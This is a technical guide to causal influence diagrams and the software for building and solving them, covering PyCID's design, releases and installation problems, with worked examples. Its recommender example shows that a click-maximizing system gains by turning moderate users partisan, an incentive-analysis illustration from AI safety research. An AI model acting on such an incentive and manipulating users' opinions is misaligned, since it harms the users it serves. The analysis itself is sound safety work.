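# Software for specifying and solving causal influence diagrams and causal games

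## What causal influence diagrams are and what software computes from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which nodes represent variables and arrows represent causal links. It shows what an agent can choose, what the agent knows when choosing, what the choice affects and which outcomes count as success. A causal game extends the model to several agents, each with its own goals. The main programs for storing these models and calculating with them are PyCID, a Python library, and older decision-analysis tools such as Hugin and GeNIe.

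Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s as a compact alternative to decision trees, and used them to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to analyse what behaviour an objective would encourage if a designer gave it to a machine-learning system. One of the paper's examples, a system that recommends posts to a user, is small but illustrates all the basic ideas.

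### A recommender as a diagram

The example has five variables. The user starts with original opinions (O). The recommender cannot observe these, but it has a model of the user (M), an imperfect estimate of those opinions, which it uses to pick a post (P). The post and the original opinions shape the user's influenced opinions (I), which are the opinions the user holds after reading the post. The number of clicks (C) depends on the post and the influenced opinions. The six arrows are O → M, O → I, M → P, P → I, P → C and I → C. As in every influence diagram, no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

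O, M and I are chance nodes, whose values the environment determines. P is a decision node, whose value an agent chooses. C is a utility node, a number the agent tries to maximize. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. By convention, chance nodes are drawn as circles, decision nodes as squares or rectangles, and utility nodes as diamonds.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. Here the only information link is M → P, so the recommender must choose without seeing the original opinions, O, although M gives it evidence about them.

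The arrows missing from a diagram matter as much as the ones drawn. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that answers questions about the weather, with a utility node for the reward it receives in training. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot directly check an answer about sunshine against the truth. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and much of the difficulty the paper studies comes from this absence.

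### Adding numbers

The graph alone does not specify how strongly variables affect one another. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the library, uses "causal influence diagram" for the graph and "causal influence model" for the version with numbers. A plainer name for the latter is "parameterised model". It adds a list of possible values for every variable and a probability table or function for each chance and utility node. A decision node gets only a list of options, because the agent determines how to choose among them. Friedl and colleagues, however, include the probabilities in what they call a diagram.

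This example uses invented numbers. Half of all users start out moderate and half partisan, and M is right 80% of the time for both kinds. The recommender can show a calm post or a heated one. A calm post changes nobody's opinions and gets a click with probability 0.5. A heated post turns a moderate into a partisan with probability 0.25 and leaves partisans as they were. Partisans, including new ones, then click on the heated post with probability 0.8, and the remaining moderates click with probability 0.2. A click is worth 1 to the recommender.

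A decision context is one combination of values of the variables that the agent observes. The recommender has two, "M is moderate" and "M is partisan". A decision rule assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context. The recommender chooses between two posts in each context, so it has 2² = 4 deterministic rules. A policy consists of one decision rule for each of the agent's decision nodes. The recommender has only one decision node, so its policy is a single rule.

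Once the agent has a policy π, every node has a probability table, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete course of events:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(o,m,p,i,c)=\Pr(o)\,\Pr(m\mid o)\,\pi(p\mid m)\,\Pr(i\mid o,p)\,\Pr(c\mid i,p)$$

The expected utility of the policy is the average payoff under these probabilities. An agent may have several utility nodes, in which case their averages add up. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, write this out for an agent *i* whose utility nodes form the set **U**ⁱ:

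$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U^i]=\sum_{U\in \mathbf{U}^i}\ \sum_{u}\ u\cdot \Pr{}^{\pi}(U=u)$$

The outer sum runs over the agent's utility nodes, and the inner sum runs over the values each node can take. If the recommender also received a penalty for complaints, the penalty would be a second utility node and would add a second term to the outer sum.

Suppose the utility counts only clicks and M is partisan. The user is actually partisan with probability 0.8, and a heated post raises that to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The chance of a click is then 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a calm post. If M is moderate, the same steps give 0.44 for the heated post, so the calm post is better. The best rule is therefore to show the heated post only when M is partisan, which gives an expected utility of 0.605. Always showing the heated post gives 0.575, and always showing the calm one gives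 0.5.

If the heated post did not change anyone's opinions, the chance of a click when M is partisan would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so turning some moderates into partisans adds 0.03. The recommender's objective does not include changing people's opinions, but changing them raises its score slightly.

### Dependence that the graph rules out

Some conclusions can be drawn from the graph without any numbers, mainly by using d-separation, a test that shows when two variables must be independent given the values of certain others. The test checks whether the known variables block every path between the two, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether a path is blocked depends on three patterns that can occur along it.

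- **Chain**, as in O → M → P. The original opinions affect the post only by way of M. Someone who already knows M learns nothing further about the post from O, so knowing M blocks this path.
- **Fork**, as in M ← O → I. The recommender's model and the user's later opinions have a common cause, which makes them vary together. Knowing O blocks the path.
- **Collider**, as in O → I ← P. Two arrows meet at I, and the rule reverses. The path carries no dependence while I is unknown, and learning I opens it. If a user ends up partisan after a calm post, that user must have been partisan from the start. After a heated post there is another possible explanation. Learning something caused by I, such as a click, also opens the path.

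A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. M alone d-separates O from P, because it blocks the chain and the remaining paths run through unobserved colliders. If the click C is also known, O and P are no longer d-separated, because knowing C opens the path through I.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains that d-separation guarantees independence in every probability distribution that fits the graph, while its failure guarantees dependence in at least one such distribution, which may not be the one at hand. In the recommender example, the graph permits a dependence that these particular numbers don't produce. The recommender's best rule makes the post a fixed function of M, so anyone who knows M knows the post, and O can add nothing, whether or not there was a click. Graphical tests for incentives likewise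 show what could happen under some choice of numbers.

### Setting a variable from outside

The d-separation test does not require arrows to represent causes. In an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph of chance variables with probability tables, an arrow only records a statistical relationship and could often point the other way without any loss. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates the difference between statistical and causal arrows with a garden sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of turning green if it is off, so overall the grass is green 51% of the time.

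A model with an arrow from sprinkler to grass fits these figures, and so does a model with the arrow reversed, given suitable probability tables. Passive observation cannot distinguish the two, but they predict different results if somebody turns the sprinkler on. Under the first model the grass is certain to be green, while under the second the probability of green grass stays at 51% because the sprinkler has no effect on it.

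The usual notation for such an act is do(S = on). To calculate its effect, one replaces the sprinkler's table with the fixed value "on", which cuts every arrow into that node, and leaves the other tables unchanged. An arrow is causal if this procedure gives the right answer for it.

In the recommender model, observing a heated post and setting one also give different click rates. When the recommender follows its best rule, 71% of the users who receive a heated post click on it. If an outsider instead forces a heated post on everybody, written do(P = heated), only 57.5% click. The first rate is higher because receiving a heated post from the recommender is evidence that the user was probably already partisan. A forced post gives no such evidence, since the intervention removes the arrow from M to P.

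Unlike sprinklers, agents may adapt to an intervention. Suppose an outside measure keeps every user moderate, do(I = moderate). If the recommender keeps its old policy, its expected clicks fall to 0.35. If it can choose a new policy knowing about the change, it switches to calm posts for everyone and gets 0.5. Hammond and colleagues call the intervention post-policy in the first case and pre-policy in the second. Anyone using a program to calculate the effect of an intervention has to know which of the two effects it calculates.

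### Several agents

In a causal game, each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent. An older model, the multi-agent influence diagram, has the same structure but does not require its arrows to represent causation. In both models, an agent's expected utility usually depends on the other agents' policies, so an agent may have no policy that is best whatever the others do. The standard substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

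Fox and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma as their first example. Two prisoners each decide whether to confess, without knowing what the other will do. The diagram has two decision nodes and two utility nodes, with an arrow from each decision to both utilities and no information link between the decisions. Each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would prefer that neither did.

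Some games have more than one equilibrium. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a confrontation between a state that threatens retaliation and a possible attacker. It has two equilibria without randomness: one in which the threat is real and the attacker holds back, and one in which the threat is a bluff and the attack goes ahead. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. Other games have no equilibrium unless agents may randomise, and then the kind of randomising the model allows matters.

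### The four jobs of the software

| Job | Input it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Store a model | The graph; numbers are optional | Five nodes and six arrows for the recommender |
| Find a best policy | The graph and all the numbers | Show the heated post only when M is partisan |
| Read incentives from the graph | The graph alone | Could the recommender gain by changing opinions? |
| Find equilibria | The graph and all the numbers, including every agent's utilities | Both prisoners confess |

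The third job interests AI safety researchers most, largely because probabilities and utilities are hard to get. Vonk and colleagues describe eliciting utilities from people as demanding work, and a designer who is still sketching a system may have no data for estimating probabilities. The arrows are easier to get because many of them follow from the design, which specifies what the system will observe and what it will be rewarded for.

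Everitt and colleagues point out that graphical results cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. In the recommender, the graph is enough to show that a gain from shifting opinions is possible. Calculating that the gain is 0.03 of a click when M is partisan requires the full set of numbers. A designer might care whether the gain is 0.03 or 0.3.

Inferring incentives from a diagram also usually depends on getting the causal relationships right. According to Everitt and colleagues, their tests for whether an agent has reason to influence a variable, or to respond to changes in it, need causal arrows. The test for value of information, which asks whether an agent could do better by observing a variable before it chooses, works on statistical diagrams too. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary of this line of research, therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it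 says that one has to know the causal relationships in the environment to infer incentives. PyCID accepts both kinds of diagram through the same commands, and Fox and colleagues warn that methods involving interventions are valid only for the causal kind, so users have to know which kind they have specified.

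## Choosing a program: Hugin, GeNIe, pyAgrum, PyCID and Gambit

PyCID is the only one of these programs that does all four jobs: storing models, finding best policies, reading incentives from a graph and finding equilibria. It is also the least well maintained. Its last release was in September 2023, and the libraries it depends on have changed a great deal since then. The decision-analysis tools (Hugin, GeNIe and pyAgrum) and the game theory package Gambit each do some of these jobs. Gambit and pyAgrum both had new releases in 2026.

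### Where the programs came from

Influence diagrams and software for them date from the same period. The earliest work Fox and colleagues cite on the diagrams is a 1976 Stanford Research Institute report by Allen Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Ronald Howard and two others. Its title, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, suggests that computers were part of the plan from the start.

Later programs let an analyst draw a diagram on the screen and solve it. Hugin comes from HUGIN Expert, a company in Aalborg, Denmark. GeNIe and its calculating engine, SMILE, come from the Decision Systems Laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, which released them in July 1998. Druzdzel (1999) reports in *SMILE* that they had more than 1,200 users in over 80 countries by February 1999. pyAgrum then made such models available in Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use, through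 a wrapper, a layer of Python code over a C++ library. PyCID, also for Python, followed in March 2021.

Gambit developed separately, in game theory. Richard McKelvey founded the project at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s, according to SageMath's *gambit* page. PyCID now relies on Gambit to compute equilibria.

### Hugin and GeNIe

Hugin consists of a graphical editor and a decision engine that other programs can call. Madsen and Kjærulff's *Applications of HUGIN to Diagnosis and Control of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the program as it was in 2007, when programmers could call the engine from C, C++, Java and Visual Basic for Applications. Madsen and Kjærulff built Hugin into the control systems of underwater and ground vehicles. In one underwater vehicle, they used it to work out why energy consumption was unexpectedly high and to compare possible responses by their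 expected utility.

Hugin can solve the same graph under two assumptions about memory. In Madsen and Kjærulff's example, the agent observes X₁ and makes choice D₁, then observes X₂ and makes choice D₂. The only information link into D₂ comes from X₂.

Under perfect recall, the agent remembers all its earlier observations and choices, so its rule for D₂ can depend on X₁, D₁ and X₂ even if the graph has a link to D₂ only from X₂. If each variable has two values, D₂ has eight decision contexts. In a limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, the agent knows only the variables with information links into D₂, so D₂ has two contexts. Limited memory is the right assumption for a system that doesn't store its past inputs. It can also require far less computation, as Madsen and Kjærulff point out.

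GeNIe is a graphical editor for Windows, and SMILE is the C++ library that does its calculations. Druzdzel describes support for multiple decision and utility nodes, submodels nested inside large models, and value-of-information calculations. Both could also read and write several other file formats, so some people could use GeNIe just to convert files. The Pittsburgh laboratory offered both free of charge for non-commercial research, teaching and personal use. By 2021 a company, BayesFusion, was publishing SMILE and its Python wrapper, PySMILE.

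Hugin is a commercial product. Licence terms and features may well have changed since 2007 and 1999, so anyone considering Hugin or GeNIe should check the current ones with the two companies. The programs' basic attraction is probably still that a person who doesn't program can draw a decision problem and get an answer.

### Analytica, a different use of the same pictures

Analytica, from Lumina Decision Systems, also displays models as influence diagrams. Max Henrion developed its predecessor, Demos, from research on policy analysis tools at Carnegie Mellon University. Each node holds a formula, a table or a probability distribution, and the arrows show which quantities are used to calculate others. A node can also represent a submodel, so users can start with an overview and open nodes to see the details.

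Analytica works by simulation, drawing random values for the uncertain quantities, passing them through the formulas and reporting the spread of results. This suits questions such as how much a tidal power station will cost to run, where most quantities are continuous and the usual alternative would be a spreadsheet. Analytica can also use linear and nonlinear programming to search for good input values. It allows feedback loops as long as each includes a time lag, whereas an influence diagram, strictly defined, has no loops.

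Most questions in this field concern what an agent would do in each decision context or what the graph's structure permits, and Analytica's simulated distributions of outcomes don't answer either directly. Analytica runs on Windows under a commercial licence, with a free edition for models of up to 101 user-defined objects.

### pyAgrum

pyAgrum uses one type of object for both ordinary influence diagrams and LIMIDs. As pyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* manual page explains, the difference lies in the solver. A user who wants perfect recall adds a "no forgetting" assumption before solving, and without it the agent knows only what the links show. This makes it easy to solve one diagram both ways and see how much memory is worth to the agent.

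pyAgrum's solver has a command for checking whether it can solve a given diagram. Other commands return the best decision rule for each decision, the maximum expected utility, and the mean and variance of the utilities. pyAgrum can also generate random diagrams and save models to files, either in its own formats or in an older one called BIFXML.

The influence-diagram class has no command for interventions, no way to assign nodes to different agents, and no built-in incentive criteria, which are graphical tests for incentives. A programmer could add these criteria, which rely mainly on d-separation, because the class has a command that tests for it.

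pyAgrum is open-source software. DepScope's *pyAgrum* entry gives its licence as a choice between the LGPL and the more permissive MIT licence, and its version in January 2026 as 2.3.2. The manual has since reached version 3.1.0. For a single decision-maker, this is the safest choice in Python.

### Gambit

Gambit works with payoff tables and game trees. A game tree, also called the extensive form, has one branch for each possible sequence of events and choices. If a player cannot distinguish certain positions, the modeller groups them into an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. Information sets can represent both facts a player never learned and facts the player has forgotten.

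Gambit includes a graphical editor, command-line tools and a Python library called pygambit. It is free software under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. It offers many methods for computing Nash equilibria and can find all the subgames of a game tree, which are the parts that can be solved on their own. In January 2026, release 16.5.0 removed the built-in method for computing subgame perfect equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in every subgame. The developers intend to replace it with something more flexible.

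Gambit does not support influence diagrams, so a user who starts with one has to convert it into a tree, by hand or with PyCID. The conversion discards information about which variables depend directly on which others, and incentive criteria rely on that information.

Gambit's development has been fast in 2026. Version 16.7.0 came out on 11 July, and four preliminary releases of version 17 followed between 13 August and 8 September. The *Install* page gives the current release as 16.7.0 in the "stable" edition of the manual and as 17.0.0-beta.1 in the newest edition.

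Version 17 affects existing code because it removes the Python objects that represented players, strategies, actions, outcomes, information sets and the nodes of the tree. Programs must now refer to players and actions by name, and to positions in the tree by the sequence of moves that leads there.

### How PyCID is built

Fox and colleagues looked for an existing Python library before writing their own. pgmpy, the best-known library for Bayesian networks, had no specific support for influence diagrams. pyAgrum and PySMILE did support them, but Fox and colleagues objected that both were hard to install, that both were harder to maintain because they mixed programming languages, and that neither covered causal diagrams or diagrams with several agents.

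The last objection was the strongest, and it still applies to pyAgrum's influence diagrams. The other two are much weaker now, because PyCID itself has depended since 2022 on pygambit, which is Python code built on a C++ core.

PyCID has no graphical editor. Users write Python code or work in notebooks, and the library draws the resulting diagram. Its licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use. The design is a stack of classes, or types of object, each of which inherits the abilities of the one before it:

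- `BayesianModel` belongs to pgmpy. It stores an ordinary Bayesian network.
- `CausalBayesianNetwork` is PyCID's foundation. It adds interventions and expected values, and lets users enter a relationship as a short function instead of a full table.
- `MACIDBase` adds decisions, utilities and agents. It calculates expected utilities and finds optimal decision rules.
- `CID` and `MACID` both build on `MACIDBase`. The first is for diagrams with one agent and the second for games.

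PyCID relies on three outside libraries for much of its computation. pgmpy calculates the probabilities, NetworkX handles the graphs, and pygambit computes equilibria after PyCID has converted the diagram into a game tree. *pgmpy* (Ankan and Textor, 2024) describes the first of these as a general toolkit for Bayesian networks that can also learn a network from data, and does not list influence diagrams among its features.

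A separate module, `analyze`, contains the incentive criteria, which cover value of information and three related concepts. A response incentive means the agent could benefit from making its choice respond to a variable. Value of control means the agent could benefit from setting the variable directly, and an instrumental control incentive means it could benefit from influencing the variable through its decision. For value of information and value of control, PyCID can also calculate the size of the benefit if the model has numbers.

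All four criteria work only for diagrams with a single decision. In 2021 Fox and colleagues expected to add versions for several decisions and several agents, but the library's current page on the module still lists only single-decision versions. For games, the module instead identifies "reasoning patterns", which explain why an agent would care about a particular decision.

Another module generates random diagrams. Researchers can use it to look for a counterexample to a conjecture or to estimate how often a property occurs in graphs of a given size.

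### PyCID's releases

The dates below come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and most of the descriptions from Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 18 March 2021 | First public package |
| 0.2.6 | 31 March 2021 | The version that the PyCID paper describes |
| 0.2.8 | 12 July 2021 | Restricts pgmpy to version 0.1.13 |
| 0.7.0 | 21 December 2021 | Function arguments must match the capitalisation of node names |
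| 0.8.0 | 29 September 2022 | Adds pygambit and equilibria in which agents randomise |
| 0.8.1 | 9 October 2022 | Speeds up the conversion of diagrams into game trees |
| 0.8.2 | 19 September 2023 | Tidies type annotations |

Version 0.8.2 was still the newest on PyPI, Python's public package index, at the start of December 2026. The last release to add a new kind of calculation was therefore 0.8.0, more than four years earlier.

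Two of these changes break older code, including many of the examples in the PyCID paper. The paper's functions refer to a node called `A` as `a`, which stopped working in version 0.7.0. Version 0.8.0 removed the paper's commands for finding equilibria, such as `get_all_pure_ne`, and users now call `get_ne` and choose a solver. The library's notebooks are a better starting point than the paper for copying working code.

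PyCID shows little sign of maintenance. An automated check recorded by Ecosyste.ms in August 2025 found no new code and no activity on reported problems in the previous 90 days. The package had 41 downloads in a month. Tom Everitt and James Fox had made about 70% of the changes to the code up to March 2023, so the project depended heavily on their time.

### Whether PyCID still installs

Around the start of 2024, a user opened a report titled "Cannot install pycid thru pip", pip being Python's standard installer. The title doesn't include a cause. The report was still open in Ecosyste.ms' *causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*, a list from about the middle of that year. PyCID's latest release, version 0.8.2, is older than the report, so no release can have fixed the problem, although a change in another library might have.

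There are good reasons to expect trouble with current versions of those libraries, starting with pgmpy. When PyCID 0.8.2 came out, the newest pgmpy was 0.1.23, going by the dates on piwheels' *pgmpy* page. Version 1.0.0 followed in March 2025, and the current version, 1.1.2, dates from April 2026. PyCID inherits from one of pgmpy's classes, so a change to that class's internals can break PyCID even if pgmpy's ordinary commands still work.

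This has happened before. Version 0.2.8 restricted pgmpy to an old version because later ones caused bugs in PyCID, according to the release notes by Fox and colleagues. The class has also been renamed since then. It is `BayesianModel` in the PyCID paper, `BayesianNetwork` in a later issue on the project's issue tracker, and `DiscreteBayesianNetwork` in pgmpy's current examples. In that issue, Everitt proposed inheriting from a simpler pgmpy class that only represents a graph. The proposal was still open in 2024.

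pygambit is probably the bigger obstacle. To compute an equilibrium, PyCID has to build a game tree out of pygambit's objects, and Gambit's version 17 removes those objects. PyCID's code cannot have anticipated this in 2023. Even the 16.x releases have dropped or renamed many commands since then.

PyCID requires Python 3.8 or later, but pygambit dropped support for 3.8 in January 2025. The next preliminary release of Gambit, 17.0.0-beta.2, will require Python 3.11. That release was not yet out in October 2026, and Python 3.10 remains usable until it is.

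PyCID should be installed in an isolated environment with software from the same period. Python 3.9 is a sensible choice because PyCID's developers used it to package version 0.8.2. pgmpy should be no newer than 0.1.23, and pygambit should be a release from 2023 or earlier. Installation may still take some trial and error, particularly if pip has to compile pygambit's C++ code. Once it works, users should record the exact version of every package so that others can reproduce their results.

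PyCID can also fail after it installs successfully. In another open report, titled "NE does not calculate for perfect recall MACID", the user MaartenCVonk says that PyCID failed to compute a Nash equilibrium for a game whose agents remember everything. Running a game with a known solution, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a wise check before relying on the equilibrium commands.

### The programs compared

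The entries for Hugin and GeNIe are based on descriptions from 2007 and 1999, and "not listed" means those descriptions do not include the feature. Analytica is left out because most of the rows do not apply to its simulations.

| | Hugin | GeNIe | pyAgrum | PyCID | Gambit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect recall** | Yes | Standard for influence diagrams | Yes, as a solver option | Yes, if the user draws every link | Yes, and version 17 can check for it |
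| **Limited memory** | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, through information sets |
| **Interventions** | Not listed | Not listed | Not for influence diagrams | Yes | No |
| **Incentive criteria** | Not listed | Only value of information, from numbers | No, but it can test d-separation | Four, for a single decision | No |
| **Several agents** | Not listed | Not listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Equilibria** | Not listed | Not listed | No | Nash and subgame perfect | Nash |
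| **Subgames** | Not listed | Not listed | No | Yes | Yes |

PyCID does not assume perfect recall, which can surprise people who are used to decision-analysis tools. In PyCID, a decision rule depends only on the variables with arrows into the decision node, so the user has to draw an arrow from each earlier observation the agent should remember. If the user omits one, the agent forgets that observation, and PyCID gives no warning.

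### Which program for which job

When a model has one decision-maker and all its numbers are specified, pyAgrum is the best choice for people who write Python. Hugin and GeNIe suit those who would rather draw the model or who need to build a decision engine into a larger product. Analytica is better for cost and risk estimates with many continuous quantities.

Of these programs, only PyCID has the incentive criteria built in. The criteria need only d-separation and path searches, so a programmer who can't get PyCID to install could rewrite them fairly quickly with NetworkX or pyAgrum. Even if PyCID installs, the single-decision limit would be a reason to rewrite them for someone prepared to work out the rules for several decisions.

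For games, the choice depends on the form of the model. Gambit can solve a payoff table or small tree directly, so PyCID is unnecessary. If the model is a diagram, PyCID saves a laborious conversion and is worth the trouble of setting up an old Python environment, especially if the question concerns interventions or subgames visible in the diagram. For a long project that needs only equilibria, writing a conversion for current pygambit might be better, since Gambit's developers are still fixing bugs.

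## Entering a decision problem as a model

Entering a model in PyCID takes two commands. The first lists the arrows and marks the decision and utility nodes, and the second supplies the numbers. Fox and colleagues demonstrate both with the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Their diagram has three nodes: the quality of the application (A), the prediction (P) and its accuracy (Ac).

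### The grade example in code

In version 0.8.2, the first command looks like this:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("A", "P"), ("P", "Ac"), ("A", "Ac")],
    utilities=["Ac"],
    decisions=["P"],
)
```

Each pair in the list is an arrow. The pair `("A", "P")` is an information link, so the predictor sees the application before choosing. A needs no label because PyCID treats a node as a chance node unless the user marks it as a decision or a utility. The graph is now complete, and the user can display it with `cid.draw()` or apply the incentive criteria to it.

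The second command turns the diagram into a parameterised model:

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    A=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    P=[0, 1],
    Ac=lambda A, P: int(A == P),
)
```

A conditional probability distribution (CPD) gives the probability of each value of a node for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Here A is 0 (a poor application) or 1 (a strong one) with equal probability. P is specified only by a list of allowed actions. Ac is defined by a `lambda`, a short Python function, that returns 1 if the prediction matches the quality of the application and 0 if it doesn't. PyCID converts the function into a table with one column for each of the four combinations of A and P.

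Users can also fill in a node with `pycid.bernoulli(0.8)`, which makes it 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or with `pycid.noisy_copy`, which reproduces a given value with a chosen probability. If their probabilities come from data and follow no formula, they can enter the whole table as a `TabularCPD`, pgmpy's table object.

Three more lines solve the model:

```python
solution = cid.solve()
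cid.add_cpds(solution["P"])
cid.expected_utility(context={})
```

The first line finds the best decision rule, which is to predict 0 when A is 0 and 1 when A is 1. The second stores that rule in the model. The third returns an expected utility of 1, because every prediction is correct.

### Adding noise and checking the result by hand

Suppose the university measures accuracy badly. It records a correct prediction as accurate with probability 0.7, and an incorrect one as accurate with probability 0.3. Only the utility function changes:

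```python
cid.add_cpds(
    P=[0, 1],
    Ac=lambda A, P: pycid.noisy_copy(
        int(A == P), probability=0.7, domain=[0, 1]),
)
```

The line `P=[0, 1]` replaces the stored rule with the original list of actions, so the user has to solve the model and store a rule again.

If *m* is the probability that the prediction matches the application, the expected utility is

$$0.7\,m + 0.3\,(1-m) = 0.3 + 0.4\,m$$

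The old rule always matches, so *m* = 1 and the expected utility is 0.7. Always predicting a high grade, or always predicting a low one, matches half the time and gives 0.5. Predicting the opposite of what the application suggests gives 0.3. These are the only four deterministic rules, so the old rule is still the best, although the noise lowers its score.

The noisy example in the PyCID paper makes 80% of applications strong and has Ac copy P itself, whereas the function above copies whether P is right. "Accuracy" is then likely to be 1 whenever the prediction is high, however poor the application. The best rule is to predict a high grade for everyone, which gives 0.7, while the original rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The paper uses the line only to show the syntax, but someone who copied it into a real analysis would solve the wrong problem.

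### Asking questions while the policy stays fixed

Once the model contains a decision rule, every node has a probability table, and PyCID can answer questions about any node. The answers below are for the noisy model with equal numbers of poor and strong applications, after the user has stored the best rule.

| Question | Command | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a high prediction? | `cid.query(["P"], context={})` | 0.5 |
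| What is the expected accuracy when the prediction is high? | `cid.expected_utility(context={"P": 1})` | 0.7 |
| What is it if somebody sets every prediction to high? | `cid.expected_utility(context={}, intervention={"P": 1})` | 0.5 |
| What is it for poor applications if somebody does that? | `cid.expected_utility(context={"A": 0}, intervention={"P": 1})` | 0.3 |

`context` holds observations, and `intervention` holds values that somebody sets from outside. The second and third answers differ because, as with the recommender's heated posts, a prediction is evidence about the application only if it comes from the stored rule.

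The last question makes sense only as an intervention. Under the stored rule, a poor application never gets a high prediction, so `context={"A": 0, "P": 1}` describes an event with probability zero, and the expected accuracy is undefined.

An intervention on any other node leaves the stored rule in place. If the user sets A to 1, the predictor follows its rule and responds with a high grade. To model an agent that adapts to the intervention, the user has to change the model and solve it again.

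PyCID can also compute the total effect of one variable on another by comparing the results of setting the first variable to two different values. In this example, changing the prediction from low to high has a total effect of zero on accuracy, because it raises expected accuracy by 0.4 for strong applications and lowers it by 0.4 for poor ones, and the two cancel out. A total effect of zero therefore does not show that a decision has no influence.

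### Mistakes that stop the program

Since version 0.7, a function's arguments must match the names of the node's parents exactly, including capital letters. According to the release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the earlier lowercase rule made models less intuitive to specify and the code "more complex and brittle". A function in the old style, such as `lambda a, p`, should now raise an error as soon as the user adds it. Any node name used as an argument must also be a legal Python name, such as `HighSchool` rather than `High School`.

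This requirement also helps users catch missing arrows. If a user forgets the arrow from A to Ac, the function for Ac still has an argument called `A`, which doesn't match any of Ac's parents.

An extra arrow that creates a loop, such as one from Ac back to P, also produces an error because pgmpy rejects loops. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests* includes a 2023 contribution that adds further checks on the list of edges.

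The software usually detects incomplete tables too, though sometimes late. pgmpy rejects a table with the wrong number of columns, and its `check_model` checks for nodes without tables and columns that don't add up to 1. Functions need more care because a Python function that doesn't cover some combination of values returns `None` for it, and the user may not see an error until PyCID tries to calculate an average.

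### Mistakes that give a wrong answer

A missing information link is the most dangerous mistake because it raises no error. A decision node has no function, only a list of actions, so PyCID has no argument names to compare with its parents. Without the arrow from A to P, the original noise-free model still solves, but the expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5, and the decision rule has a single empty context, `{}`, instead of one for each value of A. It is worth taking a minute to print each decision node's parents, as with `cid.get_parents("P")`, and compare them with what the real system observes.

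An extra information link also produces no error. It gives the agent knowledge that the real system lacks, so the expected utility comes out too high or stays the same.

Misspelled names can also go unnoticed. If the user types `("a", "P")` for the first arrow, PyCID creates a new chance node called `a`, and P no longer observes A. The new node has no table, so any calculation that involves it should fail. But the incentive criteria don't use tables, so they will be applied to the wrong graph. The misspelling shows up in the drawing as an extra circle. A circle where there should be a rectangle means that the user forgot to mark a decision.

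Utility nodes have no children by definition. Modelers may be tempted to give one a child when a score has consequences of its own, for example if the university's accuracy this year affects next year's budget. The solution is to make the score a chance node with one arrow to the budget and another to a utility node that copies it. In the drawing, the mistake looks like a diamond with an outgoing arrow. It is best not to rely on PyCID to catch it, because the expected utility may look normal even though the diagram violates a definition that the graphical tests rely on.

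Every variable in a PyCID model has a finite list of values, so the user has to divide a continuous quantity, such as a test score, into bins, and the choice of bins can change the answer. Suppose the quality of an application is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The predictor sees only whether the quality is above 0.5, and predicts either 0.25 or 0.75. Its utility is 1 minus the distance between the prediction and the true quality. The average distance is 0.125, so the correct expected utility is 0.875.

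A model with two bins for quality, each represented by its midpoint, gives an expected utility of 1 because every prediction matches a midpoint exactly. With four bins, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Every prediction is then off by 0.125, and the model gives the correct expected utility of 0.875. Solving the model again with finer bins shows whether the answer changes, but finer bins also make the tables larger.

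Language models can draft PyCID code from a description in words, and the same checks apply to their code. They may well use outdated syntax, because many published examples predate version 0.7, but that error is easy to spot. A plausible arrow that doesn't belong in the diagram is harder to notice. It helps to ask for a reason for each arrow, and for each arrow missing from a decision node, before looking at any numbers.

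### Entering the same kind of model in Hugin, GeNIe or pyAgrum

In Hugin, the user places nodes on a canvas, connects them with arrows and fills in a table for each node. Uusitalo (2006), in *Introduction to Hugin Software (with Exercises)*, teaches this with a decision about whether to take an umbrella. It rains with probability 0.4, and the forecast predicts rain on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Someone who takes an umbrella has a 0.98 probability of still having it when it matters. In the rain, happiness is 100 with an umbrella and −100 without one. On a dry day, it is −25 with an umbrella and 0 without one.

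The user types 14 table entries in total, then switches from editing mode to inference mode. The decision node then displays the expected utility of each option, which is 23.7 for taking the umbrella and −40 for leaving it. If the user sets the forecast to "no rain", these become −0.4 and −20, so taking the umbrella is still better.

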